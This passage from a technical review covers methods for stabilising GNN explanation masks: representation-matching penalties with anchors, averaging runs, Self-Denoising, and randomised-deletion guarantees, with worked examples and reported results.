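The main difficulty with learned masks is that many different masks preserve the prediction. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from sentiment analysis, with words as nodes and grammatical links as edges. The model classifies as positive a sentence saying that a film won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. GNNExplainer highlighted "definitely win some hearts" in one run and "win academy awards" in the next. The second phrase may well preserve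 the positive label, but only because the mask removed the negation.

Their repair requires the masked graph to produce similar internal representations as well as the same label. It adds a penalty to the mask objective:

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{v}\lVert s_v^{(l)} - \hat s_v^{(l)}\rVert^2$$

The usual penalties on the mask remain. In the simplest version, $s_v^{(l)}$ and $\hat s_v^{(l)}$ are node $v$'s representations in layer $l$ for the original and the masked graph. A second version collects representations from the whole dataset, groups them into about 20 clusters, and describes each node by its distances to the cluster centres, or anchors. This gives more weight to differences that are large compared with the variation in the dataset.

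Suppose two neighbours each send a message of 1, the node's representation is their sum, and the logit is that sum capped at 1. The masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) both preserve the logit but reduce the representation from 2 to 1. Only (1, 1) preserves both the logit and the representation. The added penalty on changes to the representation therefore favours keeping both edges over choosing one arbitrarily. The penalty is the same for the two single-edge masks, because they give the same representation, so it can't determine which edge to keep if only one is kept.

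Zhao and colleagues ran each explainer five times and averaged the distance between the resulting sets of top edges. The datasets were Tree-Grid, a synthetic tree with small grids attached, and the molecules of Mutag. For the top six edges, the distances were:

| Explainer and dataset | Original | With anchors |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 4.39 | 2.21 |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 1.38 | 0.13 |
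| GNNExplainer, Mutag | 4.78 | 3.95 |
| PGExplainer, Mutag | 3.42 | 1.86 |

The distance probably counts a replaced edge twice, once for the edge that leaves and once for the edge that enters, because the average for a single top edge on Mutag was 1.12, and counting each replacement once would give at most 1. If so, the number of GNNExplainer's six edges that changed between runs fell from about 2.2 to 1.1 on Tree-Grid, but only from 2.4 to 2.0 on Mutag.

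The measured instability also depends on how many edges are kept. With anchors on Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer's lists of four edges differed by 0.53 and its lists of two by 1.06. The explainer seems to select a fairly stable group of four edges but rank them differently each time.

An extended version from the same year, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, adds a variant that models the clusters as Gaussian distributions. This variant lowered GNNExplainer's distances slightly further, to 2.13 on Tree-Grid and 3.85 on Mutag. It reduced PGExplainer's distance on Mutag by more, to 1.15.

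Anchors also improved accuracy. The AUC against the known edges rose from 86.2 to 92.4 for GNNExplainer on Tree-Grid and from 83.7 to 94.5 for PGExplainer on Mutag. The method needs access to the model's internal layers and a suitable $\lambda$. On Tree-Grid, the best values of $\lambda$ for most variants were around 1, and very large values made the explanations worse because matching the representations then outweighed preserving the prediction.

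Both papers also test whether the repair hides a real difference between models. One GNN was trained to recognise small patterns attached at random to three kinds of base graph. Another was trained on data in which, according to the extended version, each pattern had an 80% chance of appearing on its own kind of base graph. This second model could partly rely on the base graph, and its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 76.5% on data without that association. Without the repair, PGExplainer ranked the pattern's edges about equally high for both models, with AUCs of 0.711 and 0.748. With the repair, the AUC was 0.795 for the first model and 0.266 for the second.

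The repaired explainer detected a change that the original missed, which is good evidence that it doesn't return the same edges for every model. But the 0.266 may exaggerate the change. A model that used only the base graph would have scored about 33% once the association was gone, so a model that scores 76.5% must still rely heavily on the patterns.

### Averaging several runs

A simpler way to handle random starts is to run the explainer several times and average the scores. This divides the random error by the square root of the number of runs, so ten runs cut it to about a third but take ten times as much computation. Averaging works well for an edge whose scores vary between 0.5 and 0.9 around a mean of 0.7.

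Averaging over runs works less well for interchangeable edges, because it makes their scores more stable but hardly stabilises which edge ranks first. If each run returns either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, the average approaches (0.5, 0.5), which correctly shows that the edges are equally important. But after 100 runs each average still has a random error of about 0.05, and this error determines which edge ranks first, so two people who each average 100 runs will disagree about the top edge nearly half the time.

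An average can also mix explanations that only work as a whole. Suppose information reaches a node through either of two chains, each made of two edges, and the output is

$$\min(1,\; a_1a_2 + b_1b_2).$$

The chains $\{a_1, a_2\}$ and $\{b_1, b_2\}$ are each enough for an output of 1. If half the runs select the first chain and half select the second, every edge averages about 0.5. Applying this average as a mask gives an output of only $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Small random differences could even rank $a_1$ and $b_1$ highest, and these two edges alone give an output of 0. The averaged list is therefore not a sufficient explanation, even though every run selected a sufficient chain.

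Grouping the runs before averaging avoids this. If six runs out of ten select the first chain and four select the second, a user learns more from seeing both chains than from seeing four scores near one half. The frequencies partly depend on the starting values, so they shouldn't be read as degrees of importance.

Explanation Ensemble, which Tai and colleagues use for comparison, averages explanations from several independently trained GNNs. Edges that all the models rely on may be good candidates for the real cause of a label, but the average doesn't describe the computation of any one model. Using five models increases the computation required by about 400%.

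### Correcting masks that change when explained again

Tai and colleagues found that GNNs with a built-in explainer often produce a different mask when they process their own masked graph. The scores that change belong mostly to unimportant edges, and Tai and colleagues believe these edges' scores depend on surrounding messages.

Their correction, called Self-Denoising and published in May 2026, uses the disagreement to lower suspicious scores. If an edge scores $m^{(1)}$ in the first pass and $m^{(2)}$ in the second, its new score is

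$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\; (1 - \eta\,\Delta)\,m^{(1)}\big), \qquad \Delta = |m^{(1)} - m^{(2)}|$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. The following invented scores show what happens at $\eta = 1$:

| Edge | First pass | Second pass | $\Delta$ | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important, steady | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unimportant, unsteady | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Important, unsteady | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
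| Unimportant, steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

The correction moves the steady important edge above the unsteady unimportant one, as intended, but it also pushes the unsteady important edge below a steady unimportant one. At $\eta = 0.5$, the unsteady important edge would score 0.64 and stay above that steady unimportant edge, while the first two edges would still change places. The formula never raises a score, so it can't recover an important edge that the first pass missed. It also lowers the score of an edge that scores higher in the second pass.

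Tai and colleagues tested the correction on four datasets and four kinds of network with built-in explainers, using ten trained models for each combination. With GIN layers, the AUC against the known edges rose in all 16 combinations. The largest gain was from 83.5 to 87.4, for an attention-based network on Benzene. Many of the other gains were small, partly because the original scores were already above 98. With two other types of layer, the AUC also mostly rose, with two drops of 0.04 points or less.

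The effect on faithfulness was mixed. For the attention-based network, the share of graphs whose predicted class changed when the model received only the explanation fell from 2.1% to 1.2% on Benzene but rose from 0.4% to 1.2% on Mutagenicity. However, the original explanations on Mutagenicity kept an average of 89% of each edge's weight, which makes it easy to preserve the prediction.

CAL, a network that separates causal from incidental parts of the graph, had the worst results. With one of the other layer types, its share of changed predictions on Benzene rose from 6.2% to 14.8%. Tai and colleagues attribute this to CAL making predictions from the full graph and not just the explanation. This is plausible, but it is also a reason to check the correction before applying it to such a network.

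With GIN layers, retraining the final classifier for ten epochs on the corrected explanations raised classification accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to about 8 points, and left it at 100% in the other. In the case with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.2% with the correction alone and to 99.8% after retraining. Retraining also changes the model being explained.

The correction adds only 4–6% to the running time, probably in part because these networks already process the masked graph to make a prediction, which is most of the work needed for the second mask. GNNExplainer cannot reuse earlier work in this way, because it needs a second optimisation to produce a second mask.

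Self-Denoising uses one kind of instability to find doubtful edges, so it isn't strictly a way to stabilise scores. The trial measured whether the corrected scores were more accurate, not whether they varied less between seeds or after changes to the graph. The main risk, suppressing too much, is greatest for models trained with a strong size penalty, where important edges also become sensitive to their surroundings. Tai and colleagues recommend an $\eta$ of 0.5 or 1 and suggest checking validation accuracy to reduce this risk.

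Training a network to produce consistent masks from the start can give more accurate explanations than the correction, but it can also fail badly. When Tai and colleagues applied such training to the attention-based network on Mutagenicity, the average edge score rose to 99.99% and the AUC fell from 91.7 to 81.8. A mask that keeps every edge leaves the graph unchanged, so the second explanation matches the first, but the mask doesn't show which edges matter. Adding a penalty on mask size prevented this and raised the AUC to 98.3.

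### Guarantees against changed edges

None of these trials establishes that an explanation will survive the worst possible change to a few edges. The bound for entropy-regularised integrated gradients ignores second-order terms and so covers only very small changes, whereas deleting an edge changes its weight from 1 to 0. Tai and colleagues do prove a bound that needs no such approximation, but it limits how far their correction can move the *prediction*, for a binary classifier that samples its edges at random:

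$$\text{change in average probability} \le \eta\sum_e m_e^{(1)}\Delta_e$$

For 30 edges with scores of 0.5 and differences of 0.1, the sum is 1.5. At the recommended $\eta = 0.5$, the bound allows the probability to move by as much as 0.75, which is too loose to be useful.

For a small graph and an explainer without randomness, one can test every change. A molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, so there are 435 ways to add or delete one edge. If each explanation takes 10 milliseconds, testing them all takes about four seconds and gives an exact guarantee for that molecule. Testing all 94,395 ways to change two edges would take 16 minutes, and testing the roughly 13.6 million ways to change three would take 38 hours. One would still have to discard the changes that alter the prediction.

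Random deletion gives a guarantee that covers larger graphs. Make many copies of the graph, keep each edge in a copy with probability $p$, and explain every copy separately. An edge's score is the share of the copies containing it in which the explainer selects it. If someone adds or deletes another edge, this can affect only the copies that would have included that edge. In all the other copies the graph is identical, and so is the explanation. Changing $m$ other edges can therefore move an edge's score by at most

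$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

Two edges can't swap places as long as the gap between their scores is more than twice this amount:

| Share of edges kept, $p$ | Gap needed for one change | Gap needed for two changes | Gap needed for three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 |

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so keeping half the edges gives no guarantee. At $p = 0.2$, suppose the lowest included edge scores 0.9 and the highest excluded edge scores 0.3. The gap of 0.6 is large enough for the guarantee to cover any single edge change, but not two. An added edge may still enter the top-$k$ list and a deleted one may leave it, so the guarantee is that at least $k-1$ of the original edges remain.

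Keeping so few edges in each copy has considerable drawbacks. With 1,000 copies, each edge appears in only about 200, so its score has a random error of up to 0.035, which the gap must also allow for. More importantly, each copy of a molecule with 31 bonds keeps only about six of them. The GNN may respond to such fragments in ways that have little to do with its prediction for the whole molecule, and a pattern of five bonds would remain intact in only about one copy in 3,000. The guarantee would hold even if the explanations were wrong, because it depends only on how many copies a change can affect.
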